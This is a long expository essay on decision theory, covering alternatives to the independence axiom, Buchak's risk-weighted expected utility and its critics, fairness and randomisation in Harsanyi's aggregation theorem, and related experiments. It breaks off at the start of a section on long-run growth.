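Chew, Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed quadratic utility in 1991. Its axiom, mixture symmetry, is weaker than betweenness. If A and B are equally good, then a mixture with 30% of A and 70% of B must be as good as one with 70% of A and 30% of B, and likewise for other proportions. The mixtures may all be better than A and B, or all worse. The formula is

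V = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ φ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

as if the agent drew from the lottery twice and assigned a value φ to each pair of results, regardless of order. If the value of a pair is just the average of two separate utilities, this reduces to expected utility.

The indifference curves are arcs of shapes such as circles, ellipses and parabolas. Starmer notes that they may bend in opposite directions in different parts of the triangle. The agent with the parabolas and the person with the circular arcs both belong to this family, since each values lotteries by a formula with squared probabilities. They violate independence in different ways, because the first prefers mixtures of equally good lotteries and the second avoids them. Mixture symmetry can therefore fit many patterns, including Allais's, but it does not predict any particular one.

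Cautious expected utility, which Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva introduced in 2015, weakens independence by treating sure outcomes as a special case. If a lottery is at least as good as a sure outcome, its main axiom requires that ranking to hold after both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery. A preference for the sure outcome over the lottery, however, may reverse after mixing.

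An agent who satisfies this axiom and some standard conditions acts as if she had several utility functions and were unsure which to use. For each function, she finds the certain sum that is as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these sums. In the following example, one function is the square root of the amount. The other counts money at face value up to $1 million but adds only 0.05 million for the next $4 million.

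| Option | Worth by the square root | Worth by the second function | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1B | $1,240,000 | $995,000 | $995,000 |
| 2A | $12,100 | $110,000 | $12,100 |
| 2B | $50,000 | $105,000 | $50,000 |

She makes Allais's choices. A certain million is worth a million under either function, so her caution doesn't lower the value of 1A. She values each of the other three options by whichever function is less favourable to it.

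In the triangle, the curve through the sure middle outcome is straight and at least as steep as any other. The other curves may be straight or bend so that mixtures are better. She never dislikes a random choice between equally good lotteries, because under each function the mixture is worth at least as much as the less valuable of the two, so its lowest value across the functions can't be below theirs. This excludes the person with the circular arcs.

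The theory gives certainty a special role without treating it as a separate good. It also makes the risky prediction that when one option is a sure thing, people will never show the opposite of Allais's pattern or of the common-ratio effect. The reversed common-ratio effect that Echenique and Tserenjigmid found in a minority of studies, and the reversed pattern reported in the Caltech abstract, are evidence that the theory doesn't describe everyone.

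### When the probabilities are unknown

Ellsberg's urn requires a different kind of theory, because the person doesn't know the chance of drawing a black ball. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility (1989) represents her beliefs by a set of probability distributions. She calculates the expected utility of each bet under every distribution in the set and judges the bet by the lowest result:

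V(f) = the minimum of EU(f) over all distributions in the set.

Their weaker axiom requires a preference between two options to hold after both are mixed with a third only if the third gives the same result in every state. Ellsberg changes the payment for yellow alone, so his change is not a mixture of that kind. They also add an axiom of aversion to uncertainty, which says that mixing two equally good bets never produces a worse one.

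Schmeidler's Choquet expected utility (1989) instead assigns each event E a single number v(E), and these numbers need not add up as probabilities do. It uses the rank-dependent formula with v(E) in place of the weighted probability, and its axiom is again independence among bets that rank the states alike. If the utility of $100 is 1 and the utility of $0 is 0, a bet that pays $100 if E happens and $0 otherwise is worth v(E).

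The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies both rules to the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow. For maxmin, the set of probability distributions includes every possible proportion of black to yellow. For Choquet, it uses the known probabilities v(red) = 1/3 and v(black or yellow) = 2/3, and takes v(black) = v(yellow) = 1/9 and v(red or yellow) = 4/9.

| Bet | Maxmin | Choquet |
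|---|---|---|
| On red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| On black | 0 | 1/9 |
| On red or yellow | 1/3 | 4/9 |
| On black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both rules favour betting on red over black, and on black or yellow over red or yellow, as people usually do. Here the Choquet values equal those a maxmin chooser would get if she were sure the urn held at least ten black and ten yellow balls.

If the set includes all proportions, maxmin is very pessimistic. The bet on black is worth nothing to her, so she would exchange it for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100. A less extreme rule gives weight a to the highest expected utility and weight 1 − a to the lowest. The bet on black is then worth 2a/3, and the bet on red or yellow is worth (1 − a)/3 + a. The usual choices follow whenever a is less than one half.

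Neither rule explains Allais's choices as it stands. When a person knows the probabilities, the maxmin set contains only one distribution and the rule reduces to expected utility, with straight, parallel indifference curves in the triangle. The same holds for Choquet if v equals the known probabilities. Letting v(E) be r(p) for events with a known probability p can explain both sets of choices, but this adds Quiggin's attitude to risk to Schmeidler's attitude to ignorance, and a person could have either without the other.

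### Describing choices and guiding them

These theories have different purposes. Starmer looks for the theory that best describes behaviour and sets aside whether its axioms are rational. Prospect theory is also meant to describe behaviour, and Machina presents fanning out as a generalisation from evidence. Dekel recommends betweenness partly as a normative standard, and Lara Buchak defends a rank-dependent formula as rational. Some supporters of maxmin use it to describe behaviour, and others defend it as rational.

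The number of theories that weaken independence is good evidence that the axiom describes people badly, though not as good as it seems, because many of the theories were built to fit the same few experiments. It is much weaker evidence about rationality, because theorists had practical reasons to give up this axiom first. A value function can exist without independence, and, as Starmer points out, independence provides most of expected utility theory's empirical content. Anyone who wants to fit new data and keep a value function will therefore relax independence.

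People also violate principles that hardly anyone would give up as standards. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of people when the descriptions mentioned lives saved, but by only 22% of another group when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths. In an experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic that Machina describes, 127 of 173 people set a higher selling price on the bet with the larger prize in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. No theory that assigns one value to each lottery allows either result, whatever it puts in place of independence.

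If common violations were enough to discredit a standard, rational choices wouldn't even have to stay the same when the same programme is described differently. A critic of independence has to explain why Allais's choices deserve more respect than choices that change with the wording. A formula that fits Allais's choices doesn't explain this, since one could write a formula for the effect of wording too.

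The rival theories help the critic by weakening the claim that economics needs the axiom, since Machina recovered many standard results without it. But the theories disagree about what to keep. The person with the circular arcs violates betweenness, and the person in Gul's theory violates the restricted independence of rank-dependent theory. A critic who wants to replace the axiom as a standard must therefore defend a particular successor, and can't choose one just because it fits Allais's choices well.

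## Is it rational to give extra weight to the worse outcomes?

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends one such successor, risk-weighted expected utility, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). It uses the rank-dependent formula, which economists had mostly treated as a description of behaviour. Buchak offers her theory as a rival account of ideal rationality, as Briggs (2015) points out in a review of the book.

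In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak adds a third attitude to utilities and probabilities, namely how much the worse possibilities count compared with the better ones. The function r in the formula represents this attitude by setting how much a gain counts when the agent has only some chance of getting it. Two people can want the same things and agree on every probability, yet one may pursue her goals cautiously and the other boldly, and Buchak thinks both can be rational.

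Buchak's main example is Rhoda, for whom r(p) = p². Rhoda values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two separate plays, because the chance that both plays reach a given utility is the square of the chance that one does. If every dollar adds the same utility for her, a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing is worth $25 to her, since two tosses would both win only a quarter of the time.

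### Two reasons for caution

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two coffee drinkers. One loves coffee but can't tolerate more than one cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of a great deal more. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. Expected-utility theory explains both preferences by giving the second cup less utility than the first. This is right about the first drinker, but the second would object that she enjoys the second cup as much as the first.

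Many economists would answer that utilities only represent preferences, so it doesn't matter what the second drinker says about her enjoyment. But her kind of caution also shows up in choices. Take a miser who values every dollar equally and shares Rhoda's r. In a coin toss, the worse result has a weight of ¾ and the better one ¼, so he will give up $3 of the better result to add $1 to the worse. He is therefore indifferent within each of these pairs of coin tosses:

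- $1 or $10, and $2 or $7
- $1 or $20, and $2 or $17
- $7 or $20, and $8 or $17

For an expected-utility maximiser, the first pair means that going from $7 to $10 adds as much utility as going from $1 to $2. Going from $17 to $20 also adds that much, by the second pair, and so does going from $7 to $8, by the third. $10 is therefore no better than $8. But the miser prefers $10, so no utility function fits his choices.

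### Rabin's theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that if curved utility explains people's caution about small bets, it also makes them absurdly cautious about large ones. The first two examples below come from Stefánsson, and the third comes from Thoma's *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). Each bet is a 50/50 gamble.

| Bet the person refuses | At what wealth | Bet she must then refuse |
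|---|---|---|
| Lose $100 or win $105 | Any | Lose $2,000 or win any amount |
| Lose $100 or win $125 | Up to $300,000 | Lose $20,000 or win $540 quintillion, if she has no more than $290,000 |
| Lose $10 or win $11 | Any | Lose $100 or win any amount |

The third example shows why. If she refuses to risk $10 to win $11, the next $11 are worth no more to her than her last $10, so each of those dollars is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as each of her last ten. If she would also refuse when $11 richer, the following $11 are worth at most 10/11 as much again. If she keeps refusing as she gets richer, a dollar is worth at most 3/20 of what it was once she is $220 richer, and at most 1/2,000 once she is $880 richer. However far these gains continue, together they are worth at most 11 times as much to her as her last $10. Losing $100 would hurt her more than all those gains would help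 her, because each dollar matters more as she gets poorer.

A risk function avoids this result. Someone who values money at face value and has r(½) = 0.47 refuses to risk $10 to win $11, but she will risk $100 to win $113. Rabin suggested a different explanation, prospect theory's loss aversion. *On Risk and Rationality*, a commentary on Buchak's theory, objects to this explanation because a change in wording can shift the reference point, often in ways that aren't rational. It also argues that Rabin's result is less troubling than it looks when applied to one person's preferences at one time. The theorem does require her to refuse the small bet over a range of wealth, but the range can be narrow, and few people who refuse to risk $10 today would accept the same bet after finding $880.

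Rabin's theorem is strong evidence that curved utility doesn't explain ordinary caution about small sums. It is weaker evidence against expected utility as a standard of rationality, because a defender can say that people ought to accept the small bets.

### Fuller outcomes and better estimates

In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2020) argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. He includes the gamble in the description of each outcome and adjusts the utilities to match. Suppose a gamble gives utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with chances of 30%, 30% and 40%. Rhoda values it at 3 + 0.7² × 2 + 0.4² × 1 = 4.14, which gives the outcomes weights of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.16. Dividing each weight by the outcome's probability and multiplying by the original utility gives new utilities of 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, whose ordinary expected value is also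 4.14.

Buchak objects that the new numbers don't measure anything recognisable. The best outcome now has the lowest utility, and the order of the outcomes depends on where zero falls on the original scale.

| Original utilities | New utility of the worst | Of the middle | Of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 6 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 0, 2, 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| −2, 0, 1 | −3.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

All three rows represent the same preferences, so the new utilities can't show how Rhoda ranks the detailed outcomes. Pettigrew's proposal would not help a critic of her choices anyway, because it lets those choices count as rational, as does Schwarz's version of expected-utility theory.

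*Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) mentions a second objection, that an agent like Rhoda has preferences that don't match her estimates of what her options are worth. If one bet pays 100 on heads and another pays 100 on tails, an expected-utility maximiser values each at 50 and Rhoda values each at 25. Pettigrew measures the error of each valuation by squaring its distance from the actual payment. However the coin lands, the maximiser's errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000 and Rhoda's to 75² + 25² = 6,250.

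Buchak replies that the value of an option measures how well it serves the agent's aims and isn't a prediction of what it will pay. Rhoda also cares more about getting the bad results right than the good ones. Buchak concedes that nobody can describe Rhoda as simply trying to estimate accurately. But the objection depends on squaring the errors. Without squaring, the maximiser's errors add up to 50 + 50 = 100 and Rhoda's to 75 + 25 = 100, so neither does better. A defender of expected utility would need a reason for squaring that doesn't already assume that averages are the right values.

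### Information and later choices

Rhoda sometimes refuses free information, like the bettor who would avoid a free tip about a horse race, and Briggs objects that she may give up a gift to do so. With the earlier utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for Allais's prizes, she values 1A at 1 and 1B at 0.9901. Suppose that before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among numbers 1 to 11, and adds a small gift for listening. If she learns that it is, she will prefer a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million, which she values at 2 × (10/11)² = 1.65, to a sure million. So if she listens, she ends up with 1B plus the gift. If the gift adds less than 0.0099 to each outcome, she refuses to listen and takes 1A. Yet she could have listened, kept the gift and still taken the million, which would have left her better off whichever ticket won.

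Briggs says this better plan was available, since Rhoda could take each step. Buchak answers that a sophisticated chooser treats her later choice as if another person would make it. If two people with Rhoda's tastes made one choice each, they might both prefer a different pair of choices, but neither would have made a mistake given the other's choice. Anyone who instead regards Rhoda as a single agent over time should let her choose resolutely.

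Buchak concedes that her theory isn't compatible with both sophisticated choice and standards of rationality that apply to a person over time. This is a serious restriction, because her theory then needs either a defence of resolute choice or the view that nobody is at fault when a person's successive choices leave them worse off.

Briggs's complaint that people who violate the sure-thing principle can't simplify their decisions is only partly true of Rhoda. In Briggs's example, someone is deciding whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. An expected-utility maximiser can value the cursed and uncursed cases separately and then combine them. Buchak shows that Rhoda can do this too, because every cursed outcome is worse than every uncursed one. But she can't divide the problem by topping, because each group would contain both good and bad outcomes, and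 the weight she gives an outcome depends on its rank among all of them.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to the philosopher James Joyce, among others, and discusses Dutch books, which are sets of bets that together guarantee a loss. Rhoda could face one if she priced her bets separately. Suppose she holds a ticket that pays $100 on heads and another that pays $100 on tails, so she is certain of $100. Each ticket alone is worth $25 to her, so she would sell both at $30 each and end up with $60. She can avoid this by considering what else she holds. Selling the first ticket would leave her with $30 and a ticket worth $25 to her, which is much worse than a certain $100. So Rhoda has to value each bet together with her others, which makes it less clear that she will be cautious about any of them.

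### One bet or a hundred

Thoma begins with a colleague of Paul Samuelson's, who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The hundred bets gain $5,000 on average and have about one chance in 2,300 of losing money.

Samuelson showed in 1963 that these answers don't fit expected utility if the colleague would refuse the single bet at any wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, he would refuse the last, so by independence he must prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning he must prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

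Buchak's theory allows both answers. Let a loss be 1 and a gain 2, with utility proportional to money. Rhoda values one bet at −1 + (½)² × 3 = −0.25, so she refuses it. Three independent bets together can lose 3, break even, gain 3 or gain 6, and she values them at

−3 + (7/8)² × 3 + (1/2)² × 3 + (1/8)² × 3 = 0.09.

| Bets taken together | Average gain | Value to Rhoda | Value per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
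| 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.36 | 0.24 |

At the colleague's stakes, a hundred bets are worth more than $4,000 to her. As the number of bets grows, the value per bet approaches the average gain of 0.5.

Thoma argues that this apparent success for Buchak undermines her theory, because people face many gambles in a lifetime. Every day they choose between a reliable bicycle and an unreliable train, or between a dull restaurant and an unpredictable one. If these choices have the same utilities as the colleague's bet, Rhoda cycles when she plans two days at a time and takes the train when she plans three. If she adds one lunch to a two-day plan, she takes the train on both days and chooses the unpredictable restaurant, though her lunch has no effect on her journeys. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities values three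 bets at three times the value of one, so the number she considers together doesn't affect her choices.

Thoma then asks which plan Rhoda should use. Joyce argued in 1999 that a decision about a small part of one's life is rational only if one can justifiably expect to decide the same way after considering everything relevant. For a resolute Rhoda, everything relevant includes the gambles she will face later. When she considers them together, she accepts nearly every small bet that an expected-utility maximiser would. She therefore loses the caution about small risks that motivated the theory.

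Buchak could let Rhoda consider as many or as few choices at a time as she likes. Thoma replies that r would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk, since a very cautious person who plans far ahead may accept a bet that a bolder person refuses when considering it alone. Giving up resolute choice doesn't help much either. A sophisticated Rhoda who knows which bet is the last will refuse it, and therefore all hundred, so she would pay more than $4,000 to bind herself to accept them. Thoma argues that even a sophisticated Rhoda should accept if there is always a good chance of more bets to come.

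The same difficulty affects Allais's problem, where the stakes are large. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, argue that Buchak's theory cannot easily produce Allais's choices once outcomes include the rest of a person's life. For example, suppose an unrelated coin toss will decide whether Rhoda's life goes well or badly in some other respect, and that this matters more to her than $5 million. The toss adds the same amount to the value of both options, so we can leave it out of the comparison. The remaining value of 1B is then half Rhoda's usual valuation plus half its plain average, which gives ½ × 0.9901 + ½ × 1.09 = 1.04. The value of 1A is still 1, so she now chooses 1B. Buchak has offered two replies, but Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, claim that both have technical and philosophical problems.

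### What the convergence requires

Stuart Armstrong proved a related result without assuming Buchak's formula in a 2009 post, *Expected utility without the independence axiom*. He takes a utility function as given and replaces independence with two conditions. An agent never prefers a gamble to getting its average for certain, and she values a gamble at nearly its average if its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is small enough compared with that average.

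Now suppose she faces many independent gambles, each with an average gain above some fixed positive amount and a standard deviation below some fixed limit. The average of the total grows in proportion to the number of gambles n, but its standard deviation grows at most in proportion to √n. For the colleague's bet, the ratio of standard deviation to average is 3/√n, which is 3 for one bet, 0.3 for a hundred and 0.03 for ten thousand. If n is large enough, accepting every gamble is therefore worth nearly the full average to her. She would do worse by refusing gambles that make up a substantial share of that average, so she must accept gambles that make up almost all of it.

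Some people who violate independence do not satisfy Armstrong's second condition. The bettor who averages a gamble's mean and its lowest payment also values the single bet at −0.25. She values a hundred bets at (50 − 100)/2 = −25 because they could lose 100 in total, although the chance of that is one in 2¹⁰⁰. Adding more bets never makes her more willing to accept. Few people would call that reasonable, so the many-bets argument is more effective against her than against Rhoda, who accepts the hundred bets.

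The bets must also be independent. If one coin toss settled all hundred, they would be a single bet a hundred times as large, which Rhoda values at −25. Many real risks are partly like this, since someone can lose her job, her savings and the value of her house at once in a recession.

Finally, Armstrong's result requires that gains and losses add together. *On The Independence Axiom* objects that the result doesn't apply when wealth compounds, because each bet then multiplies the wealth left by the earlier ones.

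The limit on spread matters most for Buchak's theory. Suppose Rhoda is offered an even chance of losing 1,000 or gaining 2,000, along with a hundred of the small bets. She takes the small bets and refuses the large one, because the small ones do little to reduce its risk. A dangerous operation or an investment of all her savings may be a risk of this kind. So her caution can still affect her choices about a few large risks, provided the rest of her life isn't even more uncertain.

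## Can a coin toss be better than both of the options it decides between?

Rhoda's caution gives her a reason to avoid gambles, and she never prefers a coin toss to both of the options it decides between. A concern for fairness can make someone prefer the toss. Suppose a mother has one indivisible gift and two children who want it equally. She thinks it would be just as good to give it to her son as to her daughter, but she would rather toss a coin than do either. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* traces the example to the economists Peter Diamond (1967) and Mark Machina (1989), and argues that even very weak requirements of equal chances conflict with independence.

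S stands for giving the gift to the son, D for giving it to the daughter, and F for the toss, ½S + ½D. Independence makes indifference curves straight, so if S and D are equally good, F must be exactly as good as either. Betweenness also makes the curves straight, and Dekel's and Gul's theories both satisfy it, so the mother can't use either theory to defend preferring the toss.

She need not be indifferent between the children. Suppose she slightly favours her daughter but still prefers the toss. Then she prefers D to S, but she also prefers ½S + ½D to ½D + ½D, which is D. Mixing each option equally with D reverses her preference, which violates even the weak version of independence.

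### Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

Diamond was objecting to an argument for utilitarianism that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, call it the Social Aggregation Theorem. It has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy them too.
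- If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society.

Society therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ.

The second condition applies independence to society, and the gift shows what this does. Let each child's utility be 1 with the gift and 0 without it. Let V(s, d) be the social value of a lottery that gives the gift to the son with probability s, to the daughter with probability d, and otherwise to nobody, with V(0, 0) = 0. If society satisfies the axioms, V must be an average over the possible results:

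V(s, d) = s × V(1, 0) + d × V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum of the children's expected utilities. If S and D are equally good, the two weights are equal, so V(½, ½) = V(1, 0) and the toss is no better than either option. With more people and more outcomes, the third condition ensures that only each person's expected utility matters, and the same averaging gives a weighted sum.

Diamond accepted independence for an individual's choices but rejected it for society's. He thought an individual may care only about outcomes, while society may also care about how it chose. S gives the daughter no chance, while F gives her the same chance as her brother.

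A LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to an AI that acts for all of humanity. It warns that adding a term for equality to the AI's utility function could lead the AI to make a choice that everyone opposes. But this warning assumes that the AI satisfies independence. Someone who gives up that assumption can value equal chances and still respect every unanimous preference.

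In an earlier argument, from 1953, Harsanyi asks what an impartial observer would choose if they imagined having an equal chance of being each member of society. An observer who might be either child has an even chance of getting the gift whether the mother gives it to the son outright or tosses a coin. If the observer cares only about getting the gift, they have no reason to want the toss. Diamond's supporter can answer that the observer's chance is imaginary, whereas the coin gives the daughter a real one. The observer's indifference therefore doesn't show that the daughter would have no complaint if the son got the gift outright.

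### Equal chances and equal results

The mother might care about equal results as well as equal chances. Suppose she could toss a coin to decide whether both children get a gift or neither does.

| Procedure | Heads | Tails | Son's chance | Daughter's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the son | Son | Son | 1 | 0 |
| Toss for one gift | Son | Daughter | ½ | ½ |
| Toss for two gifts | Both | Neither | ½ | ½ |

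If the children care only about their own gifts, each is indifferent between the two tosses, so Harsanyi's third condition requires the mother to be indifferent too. But if she hates to see one child go without while the other gets a gift, she will prefer the toss that gives gifts to both or neither. She can satisfy independence by giving unequal results a lower utility, but her preference still violates the third condition. A mother who cares only about equal chances violates independence instead, though she can satisfy the third condition.

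*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* points out that five leading economic theories of fairness deal only with outcomes. When economists extend these theories to lotteries by taking expected utilities, the theories cannot explain why someone would want to toss a coin.

### A quadratic alternative

In 1992 Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed a version of Harsanyi's theorem that allows for this wish. Individuals still maximise expected utility, and society still respects unanimous preferences. But social preferences satisfy mixture symmetry, the axiom of quadratic utility theory, instead of independence. Society also prefers to randomise between equally good options that affect people differently. Social value is then a quadratic function of individuals' expected utilities.

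A simple example with the two children is

W = s + d − k(s − d)²,

where k measures how much unequal chances matter. If k is 0.1, giving the gift to the son is worth 0.9 and a fair toss is worth 1. A biased coin that gives one child a 60% chance is worth 0.996, whichever child it favours. W rises with each child's chance, so the mother never chooses something that both children would reject.

The formula also implies that she would accept up to a 10% chance of losing the gift in order to toss for it. For example, if the toss carries a 2% chance of losing the gift altogether, each child's chance is 49% and W is 0.98, which is still more than 0.9. The limit depends on k, and the theory doesn't specify what k should be.

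### Two defences of the axiom

Broome would count fairness as part of the outcome. The daughter is denied a fair chance if her mother picks the son to get the gift, but not if he wins it in a toss. By Broome's rule these are different outcomes, since it is reasonable to prefer the second. The toss is then a mixture of two fair outcomes rather than of S and D, so preferring it to S and D doesn't violate independence.

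This redescription is more convincing here than for Allais's choices, because the daughter can complain about how her mother treated her, even if she would have lost the toss. The woman who left money for a medical programme could not identify anyone who was worse off because a cure had been uncertain.

But the redescription conflicts with Harsanyi's third condition if the children care only about who gets the gift. Both are then indifferent between "the son gets it after a toss" and "the son gets it because she picked him", so the condition requires society to be indifferent too, and the toss loses its advantage. Broome avoids this by treating unfairness as a harm to the people who suffer it, whether or not they mind. His defence therefore needs individual utilities to measure what is good for people, which may differ from what they prefer.

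*VNM expected utility theory* (2010), by the LessWrong author Academian, mentions a similar redescription but warns that it undermines the theorem, which assumes that the agent doesn't care where the probabilities come from. Academian's main defence is that the preference for a coin may be too weak to count. On this reading, the axioms cover only preferences strong enough that the agent would give up some probability of getting something important to satisfy them.

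In Academian's example, a parent has a car to give to a son or a daughter. Academian asks whether she would accept a lottery in which each child has a 49% chance of getting the car and there is a 2% chance that neither does. If she is indifferent between the children in the strong sense, she would violate independence by preferring this lottery to giving the car to one of them. Academian finds this restriction reasonable, since the parent could pick a child with a mental coin toss and favour the other one later.

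This works for a parent who would toss a coin only if doing so had no drawback, though even that preference violates the axiom if one counts weak preferences. It does not work for the mother with k = 0.1, who passes the 2% test easily. It is also not always possible to make it up to the loser later. If two patients need the same kidney, a hospital might reasonably accept a slightly higher risk of spoiling it in order to draw lots, and it may have no later chance to favour the patient who loses.

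### After the toss

Suppose the coin lands in the son's favour. If the mother looks only at what can still happen, she again has a choice between giving him the gift and tossing for it, and she again prefers to toss. If every toss carries a 2% chance of breaking the gift and she always thinks only one toss ahead, she will keep tossing until it breaks. Both children would have preferred her to stop after the first toss.

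Under Machina's rule, when her son wins the toss, she still counts the branch in which her daughter would have won. Before the first toss, a policy of tossing again only if the son wins gives him a chance of ½ × ½ = ¼ and his sister ¾. With k = 0.1, that policy is worth 0.975, less than the 1 she gets by accepting the first result. Tossing again whoever wins would keep the chances even and achieve nothing, so she gives her son the gift.

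Broome's redescription leads to the same choice without giving up separability, because "the son gets it after a fair toss" includes everything that was good about tossing. Both answers make the mother's choice depend on the past, but this is easier to accept here than in the bettor's case. Most people would tell the daughter that she had her chance, and few would see a reason to toss again.

The mother still has to decide which past chances count. Suppose she favours her son because he looks like her. Before the children were born, each was equally likely to look like her, but she can hardly tell her daughter that this was her fair chance. A theory of fair chances has to exclude such accidents, and neither Machina's rule nor the quadratic formula does.

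### Merging two AIs

A coin toss can also be the only bargain that two parties will accept. Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) suggested that two AIs that want to cooperate might merge by building a third AI to act for both. Dai's *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008) then described a case in which they would refuse to build an expected-utility maximiser. One AI wants paperclips and the other wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favoured item, and 0 otherwise. Both get 0 if they split the universe in half, and both may get 0 if they go to war.

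Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI would each have a 30% chance of success in a war, while a merged AI could achieve the paperclip goal with a probability of 90% or the staple goal with a probability of 89%. If the merged AI maximises the sum of the two utilities, it will make only paperclips. The staple AI can foresee this, so it refuses to merge. It would accept a successor that tossed a coin between the goals, which would give the two AIs chances of 45% and 44.5%. But a successor that prefers this toss to pursuing either goal outright violates independence.

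Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. If the staple goal's weight is 90/89 times the paperclip goal's, the successor is indifferent between the two goals and might toss a coin. But it has no reason to, and if it learned that one goal had become even slightly easier, it would abandon the other.

The AIs could instead toss a trusted coin first and then build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. Each AI gets the same chance as before, and the successor satisfies every axiom. A commenter on *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* proposes a general procedure of this kind. Another commenter objects that the successor doesn't represent the pair's joint preferences, because the two AIs have already chosen the lottery.

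The reply defeats the claim that rational AIs may have to build an irrational one. Whether anyone still violates independence depends on whether the pair counts as an agent. Each AI maximises its own expected utility, and only their joint ranking, which puts the toss above both goals, violates the axiom. Tossing before building the successor also prevents a version of the mother's problem. The loser would like another toss, but the successor, once it exists, has no reason to hold one. The AIs must still be unable to back out between the toss and the handover.

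In Dai's other example, two AIs disagree about the combination of a safe whose contents are worth 3 to each of them. Each can spend $1 on one guess or on something worth 2. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, so it expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from trying. A merged AI that averages their beliefs would give each guess a probability of 45%, expect only 1.35 from trying it, and so try neither. The AIs therefore refuse to merge because their beliefs differ, not because they prefer to randomise. This fits Mongin and Pivato's point that Harsanyi's theorem does not extend well to people who disagree about probabilities.

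### Do people choose to randomise?

Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested whether people deliberately give different answers to the same question. Eighty students in Los Angeles chose between pairs of lotteries, and one randomly selected round determined their pay for these choices. In one pair, the first lottery paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar.

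When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of subjects changed their answer to at least one question. When the same question came three times in a row, and subjects knew it would, 71% still did. Subjects changed their answers almost only when neither lottery was clearly better. In a questionnaire, most of those who had changed their answers said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge.

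Indifference could explain why people vary their answers, but not why they would pay to randomise. Agranov and Ortoleva also let subjects pay one token (five cents) to have a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. An expected-utility maximiser would never pay, because the toss can't be worth more than the better lottery. Some of these choices were probably mistakes, since 4% of subjects paid for the coin even when one lottery was plainly better, but 24% paid on the hard questions.

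Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, review later experiments. In one, subjects set the probability of getting a certain sum rather than an even chance of $20. On average they wanted to mix the two whenever the certain sum was between $5.30 and $12. Independence allows mixing only when a subject is indifferent between the two options, which can happen at only one sum in that range. Early results from another study suggest that people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses, which violates betweenness in both directions.

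Researchers disagree about the cause. *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the variation in repeated choices and found that it depended on conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme results. Neither difficulty nor mental load explained it. But *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney) used an experiment to separate three explanations of why people choose mixtures, and attributes most of these choices to stochastic choice. A real preference for mixtures and an inability to compare the options each explained only a small share. If that result holds more widely, most chosen mixtures are weak evidence against the axiom.

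These experiments mostly concern a person's own winnings, where fairness plays no part. Agranov and Ortoleva's review includes some that are closer to the mother's choice. In a study by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, people could take €7.50 for themselves, take €5 and give another person €5, or toss a coin to decide between these options. About a third chose the coin, compared with 6% when both options were goods for themselves alone. In a study by Miao and Zhong, about half preferred some random mixture of two ways of dividing money.

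So people randomise more readily when someone else's share is involved, but their motive may not be Diamond's. A person who tosses a coin between €7.50 for herself and €5 each for herself and the other person may be compromising between selfishness and generosity. The mother has no such compromise to make, because she gains nothing for herself whichever child wins.

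## Does maximising long-run growth violate independence?

Armstrong's result about many small bets doesn't cover wealth that compounds. Suppose someone puts all her wealth into every toss of a fair coin, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. Her expected wealth grows by 5% per toss, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = $90.

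The geometric expectation measures this typical result. It is the product of the possible values, each raised to the power of its probability:

G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ.

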